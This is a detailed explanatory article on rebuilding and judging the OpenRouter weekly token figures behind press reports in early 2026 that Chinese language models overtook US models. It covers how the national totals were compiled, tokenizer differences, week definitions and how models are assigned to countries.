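# The OpenRouter token figures behind China's February 2026 overtaking of US AI models: how to rebuild and judge them

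## What OpenRouter is and what was reported

OpenRouter is a US company that gives software developers access to many companies' language models through one account. It also publishes figures on how much text its customers send through each model. In late February 2026, news outlets in China and elsewhere used those figures to report that Chinese models had overtaken US models for the first time. They compared the total number of tokens for each country's models over a week.

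### Tokens, requests and hosts

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. Input tokens are everything a developer sends, including the instructions, the question, any documents, and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what the model writes back. Companies price the two separately, and an output token usually costs several times as much as an input token.

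A developer's program uses a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Each model company runs its own API and bills separately. OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to these APIs. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, described it as a proxy for a large number of models that also provides high-level statistics on which ones its users favour.

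A developer's program sends OpenRouter some text and the name of a model. OpenRouter passes the text to a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers, then returns the host's answer and charges the developer for the tokens. The developer can insist on one host or leave the choice to OpenRouter. For a closed model, the host is the company that built it or one of its cloud partners. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, so several hosts in several countries may compete to serve it.

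The company that developed a model, called the model author, may therefore play no part in answering a request. In these statistics, a "Chinese model" is one with a Chinese author, even if the developer sending the request is in Ohio and the server answering it is in Virginia.

A model's weekly token volume is the number of tokens OpenRouter's customers sent to it in one week, plus the number it produced. Chinese reports call this figure 调用量, "call volume", which is misleading because it counts tokens rather than calls. The difference is large for agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly, with tools, to carry out a task. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and makes 20 calls, each of which adds 2,000 tokens of answers and tool results. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent resends all the earlier text each time. The first call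 has 10,000 input tokens and the twentieth has 48,000. The input for all 20 calls totals 580,000 tokens, although the job involved only 50,000 tokens of distinct text.

OpenRouter was already large before the February reports. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, reported that it had over 5 million developers using it, more than 300 models and more than 60 providers.

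### The models behind the figures

Five Chinese models and two US families account for most of what follows.

- MiniMax M2.5 comes from MiniMax, a Shanghai company, and is open-weight. SemiAnalysis, in *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, dates its release to February 12, 2026 and counts 229.9 billion parameters, of which only 9.8 billion are active for any one token. That design makes a large model cheaper to run.
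- Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, which released it in late January.
- GLM-5 comes from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai designed this open-weight model for long-running agent tasks. It accepts up to 200,000 tokens of input.
- DeepSeek V3.2, from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, is open-weight too, and by February it was the oldest of the five.
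- Step 3.5 Flash comes from StepFun in Shanghai. OpenRouter offered a version of it at no charge.
- Gemini 3 Flash is the fast, cheaper member of Google's Gemini 3 family. It is closed, and OpenRouter listed it as a preview.
- The Claude models are Anthropic's, also closed, and cost more than the Chinese models here. OpenRouter counts each version separately.

M2.5 came out on Thursday, February 12, so it was available for at most four days of the week in which Chinese models first took the lead. Johnston and Incera (2026), in *Generative AI Digest*, list February launches from MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot. They describe OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that runs on the user's own computer, as the most talked-about AI story of the month.

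### The totals as reported

The table gives the figures in trillions of tokens. Each row is a calendar week, Monday to Sunday in UTC. Each number is the total for the models assigned to one country.

| Calendar week, 2026 | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2–8 | 2.27 | |
| February 9–15 | 4.12 | 2.94 |
| February 16–22 | 5.16 | 2.7 |
| February 23–March 1 | | |
| March 2–8 | 4.19 | 3.63 |

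GMT8 Press' *China's AI usage surpasses the United States for the first time* (2026), dated February 26, gives four of these numbers and reports that the Chinese total rose 127% over three weeks. That matches the first row, because 5.16 divided by 2.27 is 2.27, a rise of 127%. GMT8 Press gives no US total for February 2–8, so the table cannot show how far behind Chinese models were before they took the lead.

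The March figures come from National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, or NBD), a Chinese financial newspaper. Its March 9 headline put the Chinese total at 4.19 trillion tokens, up 34.9%, and said Chinese models had passed the US "again". The following week's article, *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜* (Song Xinyue 宋欣悦, 2026), reported 4.69 trillion tokens for Chinese models for March 9–15, up 11.83%, and 3.294 trillion for US models, down 9.33%. Those changes imply that the previous week's totals were 4.19 trillion for China (4.69 / 1.1183), which matches the headline, and 3.63 trillion for the US (3.294 / 0.9067).

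The row for February 23–March 1 is blank because the headlines gave no national totals for that week. NBD's March 2 headline reported instead that M2.5's tokens had fallen 37% and that GLM-5 had dropped off the list.

### Who compiled the figures

OpenRouter's leaderboard ranks models. On February 22, M2.5 was first with 2.83 trillion tokens, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 1.1 trillion, GLM-5 with 950 billion, Gemini 3 Flash with 838 billion and DeepSeek V3.2 with 742 billion. Each entry shows the model author's name and a percentage change, but no country. To get "5.16 against 2.7" from this list, somebody had to decide which models were Chinese and which were American, then add up the tokens for each group.

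That somebody was a reporter at NBD. In a report of February 28, CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, credited NBD with the figures of 5.16 trillion and 2.7 trillion tokens, though the same report opens by attributing the overtaking to data "released by" OpenRouter. In an article on the week of October 5–11, *再度包揽全球前五！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增长50.96%*, Song (2026) wrote that NBD calculates its totals from OpenRouter's data. Both of Song's articles limit the national totals to 上榜 ("on the list") models, the most-used ones that OpenRouter's weekly chart names individually.

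Most outlets credited OpenRouter but not the newspaper, NBD. GMT8 Press credits the numbers to OpenRouter alone, yet its headline, which includes "four large models dominating the top five globally", is close to a translation of one on NBD's site (四款大模型霸榜全球前五). The NBD page with that headline is dated March 1, three days after the English version, so NBD's text must have been circulating before that page appeared, unless both articles derive from an earlier one. NBD's site is the place to start looking for the originals, since the versions on the technology site 36Kr are reposts.

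Small details changed as other outlets repeated the story. In Hong Kong, TVB News' *China's AI models surpass US on usage rankings for the first time* (2026), published on February 27, credited OpenRouter and dated the first overtaking to "from last Monday through Sunday". On that date the phrase most naturally means February 16–22, a week later than in NBD's series. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US... What’s the Reason?* took the figures from Hong Kong's Sing Tao Daily, which had attributed them to OpenRouter, so the Korean report was at least three steps from the leaderboard. It also described the setting as "global open-source AI platforms", although OpenRouter also carries closed models such as Claude and Gemini.

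News reports strayed further from the source in their wording than in their numbers. GMT8 Press wrote of "China's AI usage", which sounds like use by people in China. CGTN wrote of "global token usage", though the data came from a single platform. CGTN's report also mixed two periods. It gave M2.5 about 1.7 trillion tokens for "this week", while the 5.16 trillion came from the week before. M2.5, the leading Chinese model, had stood at 2.83 trillion on the leaderboard six days earlier, so it was already losing traffic as news of China's lead spread.

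On February 25 Dataconomy, a technology news site, published another total that also put Chinese models ahead. Drawing in part on China's Science and Technology Innovation Board Daily, it reported that Chinese models accounted for 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens that the top ten models consumed, or 61%. Its growth rates for M2.5 and GLM-5, 197% and 158%, match the February 22 leaderboard, but its token counts differ, with M2.5 at 2.45 trillion. This suggests that somebody read the same page at a different time. The four Chinese models in the leaderboard's top five add up to 5.62 trillion tokens, more than NBD's total for every listed Chinese model. The leaderboard counts the seven days up to the latest complete day, while NBD uses calendar weeks, and M2.5's usage was rising and falling fast enough for a shift of a few days to matter.

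Later reports also attributed the figures to OpenRouter. In March, *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) cited "rankings released by OpenRouter" when it reported that Chinese models had led for a third straight week, and it counted five Chinese models among the top nine. In April, People's Daily's *Thousand-fold surge in two years* (2026) used almost the same phrase when it reported that they had led for a full month. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) cited OpenRouter's "latest data" for a Chinese lead in the first two weeks of March. In September, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) attributed its figures of 61.2 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 21.8 trillion for US ones to data released by the platform.

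Misattributing the totals to OpenRouter makes NBD's choices look like an official statistic from a US company with no obvious stake in a Chinese lead. NBD chose which models to include, what to do with the rest, and which country to assign each one to, and those choices are open to question. The misattribution doesn't make the numbers wrong, since NBD added up OpenRouter's own counts for individual models.

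### What the claim needs

For this table to show that "Chinese models overtook US models", another person must, among other things, be able to fetch the same weekly counts from OpenRouter, assign each listed model to its author's country and get the same totals. Assigning countries is not always easy. In the week of March 9–15, Song found Hunter Alpha in seventh place with 0.666 trillion tokens. It was a stealth model, which OpenRouter offers under a code name before its author is announced. Its tokens alone exceeded the previous week's Chinese margin of 0.56 trillion.

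The chart groups the models it does not name under "Others", which counts toward neither national total. In February 9–15 the Chinese margin was 1.18 trillion tokens, so Chinese models led on the whole platform unless US models in "Others" outran Chinese ones there by more than that. In the October week, Song put the platform total, including "Others", at 172 trillion tokens, with 86.74 trillion for listed Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for listed US ones. That leaves 66 trillion, 39% of the traffic, outside both national totals. By then the Chinese margin had grown to 68 trillion, so the lead would have held even if every model in "Others" were American, but the February margins do not guarantee this.

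"Overtook" also suggests a lasting change, but a newly released model can draw a burst of trial traffic that fades within weeks. The headlines were about AI models in general, while OpenRouter's count leaves out people who type into ChatGPT, companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic, and people who use chatbot apps inside China. The figures would support that broader claim only if OpenRouter's customers resembled everyone else and tokens were a fair measure of use, even though one agent can use 580,000 input tokens on a single job. The narrower claim, that listed Chinese models handled more tokens on OpenRouter than listed US models did in those weeks, requires only that the counts are correct and were added correctly.

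## How to obtain the weekly counts

Anyone can view the weekly chart on OpenRouter's rankings page, which is the closest source to what NBD's reporter would have seen in February. OpenRouter's data interface requires an account, but it is better for rebuilding the totals because it gives exact figures for any chosen week and covers 50 models instead of the chart's nine.

### The public chart

The "Top Models" chart names nine models for each week and groups the rest as "Others". The September version of the notes to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) defines "Others" as models outside the top ten. The two descriptions agree if "Others" counts as the tenth entry. OpenRouter used that layout in its early 2026 ranking of model authors, which listed nine companies and then "others" in tenth place with 110 billion tokens. Lv's March report also counted Chinese models among a "top nine", so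 the chart probably named nine models in February.

The exact numbers behind the chart can be collected from the data that the page loads. Codesota, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, extracted 77 weeks of model counts and 53 weeks of company counts this way for its analysis *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). In the company series, a zero means only that the company fell out of the top nine that week and the chart stopped naming it. Similarly, GLM-5 may still have had several hundred billion tokens when NBD reported in its March 2 headline that the model "dropped off the list".

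Two other parts of the page measure different things. The leaderboard covers the seven days up to the latest complete day. The "Market Share" chart already groups models by author, but its unit has changed. In February, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* described the chart as a comparison of token share, but by September it described it as "text request share". Requests vary widely in size. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the average request from an agent in October carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for requests that OpenRouter classed as human.

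### The data interface

OpenRouter says the rankings-daily interface provides the same data that powers its public rankings page. For each day, it returns the 50 models with the most tokens, plus a row called "other" that totals the rest. The data begin on January 1, 2025. Any OpenRouter key works. A single request covers the whole period, so the limits of 30 requests a minute and 500 a day don't matter here.

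The request needs three settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| `start_date` | `2026-02-02` |
| `end_date` | `2026-03-08` |
| `period` | `week` |

The request covers the 35 days from Monday, February 2, through Sunday, March 8, including both dates. The `week` setting groups days by ISO week, which starts on Monday, so the result is five complete weeks that match NBD's. If you leave out the dates, you get only about the last month of data.

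The `period` setting is in OpenRouter's late-2026 documentation but not in the June version, *Daily token totals for top 50 models*. Without it, the interface returns daily rows, up to 1,785 for these dates, and the reader adds them up for each Monday-to-Sunday week. Comparing these sums with the weekly totals that `period` returns is a useful check. A model outside the top 50 on a given day is counted under "other" that day, so small models' totals may be slightly lower when summed from daily rows. The nine largest models shouldn't be affected.

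Each row has three fields, and a short block of information about the request comes with them:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `date` | The UTC day, or the start of the week if the request groups by week |
| `model_permaslug` | OpenRouter's permanent name for the model version, such as `openai/gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, or `other` |
| `total_tokens` | Input plus output tokens |
| `as_of` | When OpenRouter generated the response |
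| `start_date`, `end_date` | The dates OpenRouter actually used |
| `version` | The version of the dataset |

The interface sends `total_tokens` as text so that very large numbers aren't cut off. A spreadsheet or script must convert it to a number before sorting or adding. Otherwise, a descending sort puts 950 billion above 2.83 trillion, because text is compared from the first digit and 9 is higher than 2.

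The interface also has optional filters, which should stay empty when obtaining the weekly counts. Filtering by a category, such as programming, returns estimates scaled up from a sample. Other filters keep only part of the traffic, such as requests of a certain length.

The response is worth saving with its `as_of` time, because OpenRouter continuously adds events to the underlying table and a total fetched later could differ a little from one a reporter saw in February. OpenRouter also requires anyone who republishes the data to cite its rankings page and the `as_of` time.

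To match NBD's method, a reader keeps the nine largest named rows for each week and then assigns each model to a country. The next section covers the country assignments.

### What the counts include

**Input and output.** Aubakirova and Midha counted reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working through a problem, as output. The interface gives only the sum of input and output, so it doesn't show how much a model wrote. According to OpenRouter, input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October 2026. Treating the total as a measure of AI-written text, or comparing it with another company's figure for output alone, would therefore be a large mistake.

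Each day in the counts runs from midnight to midnight UTC, which is 8 a.m. to 8 a.m. in Beijing. A week counted in Beijing time would start and end eight hours earlier. For February 9–15, that would replace eight hours after M2.5's release with eight hours before it, lowering the Chinese total. Eight hours is about 5% of a week, so the choice of time zone matters mainly around a launch.

**Free and paid versions.** OpenRouter ranks the free and paid versions of a model separately, and the free version's name in the data ends in `:free`. On the late-February leaderboard, for example, Trinity Large Preview (free), from the US company Arcee AI, was ninth with 444 billion tokens. A model's full total is the sum of the tokens for all its versions.

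The split can also change which models make the list. Suppose a model had 300 billion paid tokens and 300 billion free ones. Combined, they would have ranked it eighth on that leaderboard. Listed separately, neither version would have reached the top ten, and both would have fallen under "Others". The same can happen when a company releases an update under a new name. In September OpenRouter listed two dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash separately, with 11.5 trillion and 4.32 trillion tokens.

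OpenRouter leaves out requests that a user or app keeps private and doesn't say how much it omits, so this gap can't be corrected from public data. If private customers used the same mix of models as everyone else, both national totals would be too low by the same proportion and the comparison would still hold. But if, say, large companies kept their requests private and preferred Claude, the US total would be too low by a larger proportion than China's.

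### Why a token isn't a fixed unit

A tokenizer splits text into tokens for a language model, and companies design their own. OpenRouter uses the counts that each provider reports, and its documentation warns that tokens in different providers' rows are therefore not directly comparable.

Suppose two companies, A and B, use different tokenizers. A's splits "internationalization" into two tokens, "international" and "ization", while B's splits it into five, "intern", "ation", "al", "iz" and "ation". The relative difference would be smaller over a whole document, since both tokenizers would keep common words as single tokens. If A averages four characters per token, the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them*, and B averages 3.2, a text of a million characters is 250,000 tokens for A and 312,500 for B.

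If developers sent four million such texts to each company in a week, A would show 1 trillion tokens and B 1.25 trillion. B would rank above A, with a count 25% higher, although both had processed the same text.

The software company TensorZero sent identical inputs to several model companies' official token counters for *Stop comparing price per million tokens* and got "wildly different token counts". The models whose prices it compared came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so even the US total combines tokens of different sizes. The test doesn't show whether Chinese tokenizers split text more or less finely than American ones.

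If developers had sent equal amounts of text to each country's listed models, the Chinese models would have had to split it into 40% more tokens to account for their lead in the week of February 9–15 (4.12 / 2.94). They would have needed 91% more for February 16–22 and only 15% more for March 2–8. Tokenizers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the lead in the second week. They could plausibly account for the March lead, or the actual lead in text processed that week could be larger than the token counts show.

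To compare the amount of text rather than tokens, a reader can run the same sample of code and prose through each listed model's tokenizer, then divide the model's total by its tokens per thousand characters. Open-weight models normally come with their tokenizers, and closed models have official counters like those TensorZero used. The comparison would be rough because nobody outside OpenRouter knows the mix of languages and code in the real traffic.

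### Whether the same rules applied in February

OpenRouter's published explanations of these rules date from later in 2026. The late-February rankings page had no notes on method, and neither did OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* some weeks later, when Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro was in first place. Earlier evidence supports some of the rules. In their December 2025 study, Aubakirova and Midha added input and output tokens together and summed them by week in UTC. Trinity Large Preview (free) had its own line, which shows that OpenRouter was already ranking free versions separately.

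The evidence on private requests and tokenizers is weaker. According to OpenRouter's general help page, the company receives token counts from the provider and bills by them. This is consistent with the tokenizer rule, but that page is also a later version. The interface covers January 2025 onward, and its documentation gives one tokenizer rule for the whole period, so February data fetched today should follow that rule, even if the chart used a different one at the time.

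To test whether OpenRouter's counting has changed, a reader can request daily rows for the middle of February, add up each run of seven days and check whether any run matches the February 22 leaderboard's figures for both M2.5 (2.83 trillion tokens) and Kimi K2.5 (1.1 trillion). If one does, OpenRouter probably still counts those models the same way. Otherwise, it has either revised the data or changed how it counts since then.

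### Calendar weeks and trailing weeks

"This Week" on OpenRouter's leaderboard covers the previous seven days, so it matches one of NBD's calendar weeks only on a Monday (UTC), once Sunday's data are complete. On Tuesday, February 24, it would have shown February 17–23.

The difference is greatest just after a launch. If a model were released on Thursday, February 12 and handled a steady 0.3 trillion tokens a day, its total for the calendar week of February 9–15 would be 1.2 trillion, from four days of use. On the following Thursday, the leaderboard would cover February 12–18 and show 2.1 trillion, which is 75% more even though daily use hadn't changed.

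It can be hard to tell which kind of week a number covers, as with the 61% share for Chinese models that circulated in late February. Gülen's (2026) Dataconomy article, *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reported that figure alongside totals for the top ten models. NBD's totals for February 16–22 give Chinese models 66% of combined Chinese and US tokens.

| | Late-February snapshot | NBD, February 16–22 |
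|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 5.3 trillion | 5.16 trillion |
| Other models counted | 3.4 trillion | 2.7 trillion |
| Chinese share | 61% | 66% |

The Chinese totals are close, and most of the gap is in the US totals. Part of it may be because one list has ten models and the other has nine. The tenth model on the February 22 leaderboard was a US one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its 437 billion tokens would cover more than half of the 0.7 trillion difference. A different seven days or a different choice of models could account for the rest.

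Gülen said that OpenRouter published the data on February 24 but gave no start or end dates for the snapshot. The snapshot's counts were 2.45 trillion tokens for M2.5, 1.21 trillion for Kimi K2.5 and 0.78 trillion for GLM-5, a total of 4.44 trillion. Subtracting that from NBD's 5.16 trillion leaves 0.72 trillion, close to the 0.742 trillion for DeepSeek V3.2 on the leaderboard. So the three counts may well come from the calendar week, and only the percentages beside them from the leaderboard.

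That would also explain why the snapshot's percentage changes match the leaderboard's while its token counts don't. Two different weeks would be unlikely to give identical changes for three models, so someone probably combined numbers from two parts of the page.

The 61% is also a share of the top ten only, though Gülen called it a share of "total token consumption". The same article put the whole platform at about 12.1 trillion tokens a week, and 5.3 trillion is 44% of that total. A later section discusses who made the models behind the remaining tokens.

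### Two totals for the same week

Adding up all the rows for a week, including "other", gives the platform total. This method can be checked against published totals for later in 2026, though they don't all agree. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* gives 182 trillion tokens for the week of November 9, while press figures based on the rankings imply about 194 trillion, nearly 7% more.

Private requests are an unlikely explanation because the rankings leave them out, which should make a total based on the rankings lower. A difference in dates is more plausible. OpenRouter reported 250 trillion tokens for the last full week of November, so traffic was growing by about 17% a week. At that rate, a seven-day window ending about three days later would hold roughly 194 trillion. This would explain the difference only if the press figures came from a trailing week. Alternatively, OpenRouter may have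 removed some kinds of traffic for its annual report, or revised the counts after the press used them.

The October totals are closer. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reported 790 trillion tokens for the month, an average of 178 trillion per week. Song's total for October 5–11 was 172 trillion. Usage was growing rapidly, so a week early in the month should be somewhat below the average. The two figures are therefore compatible, but they aren't precise enough to rule out a gap like November's.

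Requesting the rows for November 9–15 would narrow down the cause. If they total 194 trillion tokens, the annual report probably omits something, which its data and methodology section may describe. If they total 182 trillion, the press figures probably cover different days or contain an error.

For February and March, the gap mainly shows how much precision to expect. A 6% error in a platform total of 12.1 trillion would be about 0.75 trillion tokens. Even if all of those tokens had been wrongly credited to Chinese models, they would still have led in both February weeks, by margins larger than the error (1.18 trillion and 2.46 trillion before correction). In the week of March 2–8, the margin was only 0.56 trillion, so an error of that size could have reversed the order.

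## How to add up the Chinese and US totals

For two March weeks, the token counts for the listed Chinese models add up almost exactly to NBD's total. The February totals and the US totals are harder to reproduce because the news coverage gave fewer counts for individual models.

### The Chinese total in March

Four models account for the whole Chinese total for March 9–15:

| Model | Tokens, March 9–15 (trillions) |
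|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.75 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.04 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.56 |
| **Sum** | **4.69** |

NBD reported exactly 4.69 trillion tokens. That total excludes any other Chinese model that developers used on OpenRouter that week, such as GLM-5 or one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The figures for the week before match the reported total nearly as well. M2.5 had 1.87 trillion tokens, and two other models, presumably Step 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, had 0.83 and 0.75 trillion. Kimi K2.5's count has to be estimated from the following week, when it fell by about a quarter to 0.56 trillion, so it started at about 0.75 trillion. The four add up to 4.20 trillion, and rounding could easily explain the 0.01 trillion difference from the reported 4.19 trillion.

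These sums support Song's description of the totals as covering only listed models. In *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed that* (2026), the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn likewise described the next week's total, 7.359 trillion tokens for March 16–22, as the sum for five Chinese models in the top nine: Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, Step 3.5 Flash, M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 Turbo.

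For March 23–29, Li (2026), in *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week*, reported 9.82 trillion tokens for six Chinese models in the top nine and 9.857 trillion for "Chinese large models", with no mention of a top nine. The two totals differ by only 0.4%, so the larger one probably covers the same six models, with the figures read at a slightly different time. A count of every Chinese model on the platform would almost certainly have differed more from the first total.

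### The Chinese total in February

NBD's totals for February 16–22 should fall between the totals from two copies of OpenRouter's leaderboard, nearer the first. The copy published on February 22 covers February 15–21, starting one day earlier than NBD's week, and the copy published on February 25 covers February 18–24, starting two days later than NBD's week.

| Tokens (trillions) | February 15–21 | NBD, February 16–22 | February 18–24 |
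|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.83 | | 2.09 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.10 | | 0.88 |
| GLM-5 | 0.95 | | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.74 | | 0.77 |
| **Four Chinese models** | **5.62** | **5.16** | **4.53** |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | | 0.91 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.64 | | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.63 | | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.55 | | 0.51 |
| **Four US models** | **2.66** | **2.7** | **2.76** |
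| Trinity Large Preview (free) | 0.44 | | 0.49 |
| **Five US models** | **3.10** | | **3.25** |

(Grok is the model family of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.)

NBD's week begins a third of the way from the start of the first window to the start of the second. Interpolating between the two windows' totals, 5.62 trillion and 4.53 trillion, gives 5.26 trillion. This is 2% above NBD's Chinese total, which is good agreement for a method that assumes steady change from day to day.

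The middle column has no counts for individual models because the published ones conflict. Adding the leaderboard's count for DeepSeek V3.2 to the late-February snapshot that Gülen reported gives 5.18 trillion tokens for the four models, including 0.78 trillion for GLM-5. But Ullah (2026), in *Chinese AI models account for 61% of OpenRouter token usage*, took the same snapshot from another writer and put GLM-5 at 0.881 trillion. That raises the sum to 5.28 trillion, which is closer to the snapshot's own Chinese total of 5.3 trillion.

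Both versions give Kimi K2.5 1.21 trillion tokens, which is doubtful because that is more than its count on either leaderboard and its use was falling at the time. If Ullah's figure for GLM-5 is right and Kimi K2.5 had about 1.08 trillion, the four models still add up to 5.16 trillion. The total is therefore more certain than the figures for individual models, and only the weekly rows from the data interface can show how it divides among them.

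A reader can estimate the token counts for February 9–15 from the percentages on the February 22 leaderboard, which compare each model with the previous seven days, February 8–14. M2.5 rose 197% to 2.83 trillion tokens, so it had 0.95 trillion before. GLM-5, up 158%, had 0.37 trillion. Kimi K2.5, down 20%, had 1.38 trillion, and DeepSeek V3.2 had barely moved from 0.74 trillion. Together, the four models had 3.44 trillion tokens in the earlier week.

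NBD's week started a day later, so it excludes February 8 and includes February 15. M2.5 and GLM-5 were new and contributed little or nothing on February 8. If each model's usage on February 15 matched its daily average for the following week, that day adds about 0.54 trillion tokens and brings the sum to 3.98 trillion. NBD reported 4.12 trillion, 3% more. The estimate supports NBD's total but is too rough to show whether NBD counted a fifth Chinese model.

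M2.5's monthly count is a separate check on these numbers. KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage*, dated February 26, reported 4.55 trillion tokens for the model that month. The two leaderboard weeks account for 3.78 trillion, leaving 0.77 trillion for the three or four days after February 21, or roughly 0.19 to 0.26 trillion a day. Two days later, CGTN (2026) reported a weekly count of 1.7 trillion, which averages 0.24 trillion a day, within that range.

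The leaderboard also shows roughly how far behind Chinese models were before they took the lead. In the copy that OpenRouter published on February 7, covering January 31–February 6, three Chinese models made the top nine: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax's older M2.1. Together they had 1.89 trillion tokens, compared with 2.97 trillion for the six US models. NBD's Chinese total for February 2–8 was higher, at 2.27 trillion, but its window ended two days later and Kimi K2.5 was growing very fast. The Chinese total then rose past the US total, which was still about 3 trillion in the week of the overtaking, when NBD put it at 2.94 trillion.

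### The US totals

NBD's US total for February 16–22 appears to be missing a model. The method used for the Chinese models gives 2.69 trillion tokens for four US models that week, and NBD reported 2.7 trillion. But only four of the nine models named in the chart were Chinese, so the US total should have included five. The fifth was probably Trinity Large Preview, which would have brought the total to about 3.15 trillion. The closest alternatives for ninth place, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were also American, and adding either would have had a similar effect.

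NBD's reporter may not have realized that Arcee AI, a small company, is American, or the chart may have named only eight models that week. Including Arcee's Trinity in the US total would have cut the Chinese lead from 2.46 trillion tokens to about 2.0 trillion.

The leaderboard can't be used to check the US total for February 9–15, because saved copies of the page include each model's percentage change but not the arrow showing whether it rose or fell. For the Chinese models, press reports or the size of the change show the direction. For the four leading US models, the direction is unknown, so their total that week could be anywhere from 2.3 trillion tokens, if all four then rose, to 3.2 trillion, if all four then fell. That range is wide enough to include almost any plausible figure, including NBD's 2.94 trillion.

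Counts for individual US models are also missing for March 2–8 and March 9–15, so the best check on the US total uses figures from later in March. Li put that total at 3.007 trillion tokens for March 23–29. Six of the top nine models were Chinese, so the total can include only three US models. On OpenRouter's March 27 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1.02 trillion tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1.01 trillion and Gemini 3 Flash had 0.95 trillion, which add up to 2.98 trillion.

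The "US total" therefore covered a shrinking number of models. Six US models made the top nine in early February, but only three did by the end of March. The list has a fixed number of places, so when a Chinese model enters, another model drops out and its tokens move to "Others". If that model is American, the US total falls even if people use the model as much as before.

This may have happened in the week of March 9–15, when the US total fell from 3.63 to 3.29 trillion tokens. Four of the nine listed models were Chinese both that week and the week before, but Hunter Alpha joined the list in the second week, leaving four places for US models instead of five. A model that just missed the list could have had up to 0.56 trillion tokens, the lowest listed count (Kimi K2.5's), which is more than the 0.34 trillion fall.

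### Which country a model belongs to

OpenRouter's model names make most assignments easy, because the part before the slash identifies the author. MiMo-V2-Pro, for instance, is `xiaomi/mimo-v2-pro`. Two short lists cover nearly every model in these weeks:

| Country | Author names on OpenRouter |
|---|---|
| China | `minimax`, `moonshotai`, `z-ai`, `deepseek`, `stepfun`, `xiaomi` |
| United States | `google`, `anthropic`, `x-ai`, `arcee-ai` |

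Assigning models by author is one of several defensible choices. Another is to assign tokens to the country where the host's servers are, so that a Chinese open-weight model running on US servers would add to the US total. Moving tokens from one side to the other changes the margin by twice the amount moved. For March 9–15, moving 0.70 trillion tokens, or 40% of M2.5's traffic, would have erased the Chinese lead of 1.40 trillion. Host-based totals could therefore have put the US ahead in a week when NBD had China well ahead.

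Tokens could also be counted by the customer's country. Gülen quoted OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as saying that Chinese open-weight models are used disproportionately in "agentic flows run by U.S. firms", so this would also make many "Chinese" tokens American. But the public ranking data have no column for the host or the customer, so an outsider can only build national totals by the model author's country. These totals measure whose models developers chose, not where the computing took place or who paid for it.

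The author rule still needs a definition of "Chinese". Aubakirova and Midha, who studied OpenRouter traffic with OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), assigned each model to the place where its author mainly developed it. They counted organizations in China, Taiwan and Hong Kong as Chinese and grouped all others as "Rest-of-World". Including Taiwan and Hong Kong doesn't change the February and March totals, since all the Chinese models named here come from companies in mainland China. The "Rest-of-World" group matters more when comparing the study with NBD's series, because it would include a model from the French company Mistral, which NBD's comparison would leave out of both totals.

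Fine-tuned models are harder to assign to a country. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually for a particular job, and anyone can do it to an open-weight model. TNG Tech, a German company, adapts DeepSeek's models and publishes the results. These models are German by place of development, and Aubakirova and Midha listed TNG Tech as a separate author. Codesota counted TNG Tech among the Chinese labs, in effect classifying its models by where the original model was developed.

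In Aubakirova and Midha's table of leading open-weight developers, TNG Tech's models processed 1.13 trillion tokens over about a year. The five Chinese developers in the table totaled 23.3 trillion, so counting TNG Tech as Chinese would have raised that total by 5%.

A larger case came up in March. Lv reported that the US company Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had built its new model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 and at first hadn't said so. Composer 2 is American by author but Chinese by ancestry. It wasn't among the listed models, so its classification didn't affect NBD's totals. But the case shows that any rule based on ancestry can be hard to apply, because outsiders may not know what a model was built from.

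The author rule is better for checking NBD's work because it matches NBD's sums and readers can apply it using only the model names. It fails only when OpenRouter hides the author.

### Hunter Alpha

The stealth model Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on March 11, 2026, free of charge. Many users guessed that it was DeepSeek's next model, V4. According to LabIndex's *MiMo-V2-Pro*, the model's output identified it as a Chinese AI model when Reuters tested it. This is weak evidence that it was Chinese, because such output can come from a model's training text. NBD left Hunter Alpha's 0.666 trillion tokens out of the Chinese total for March 9–15.

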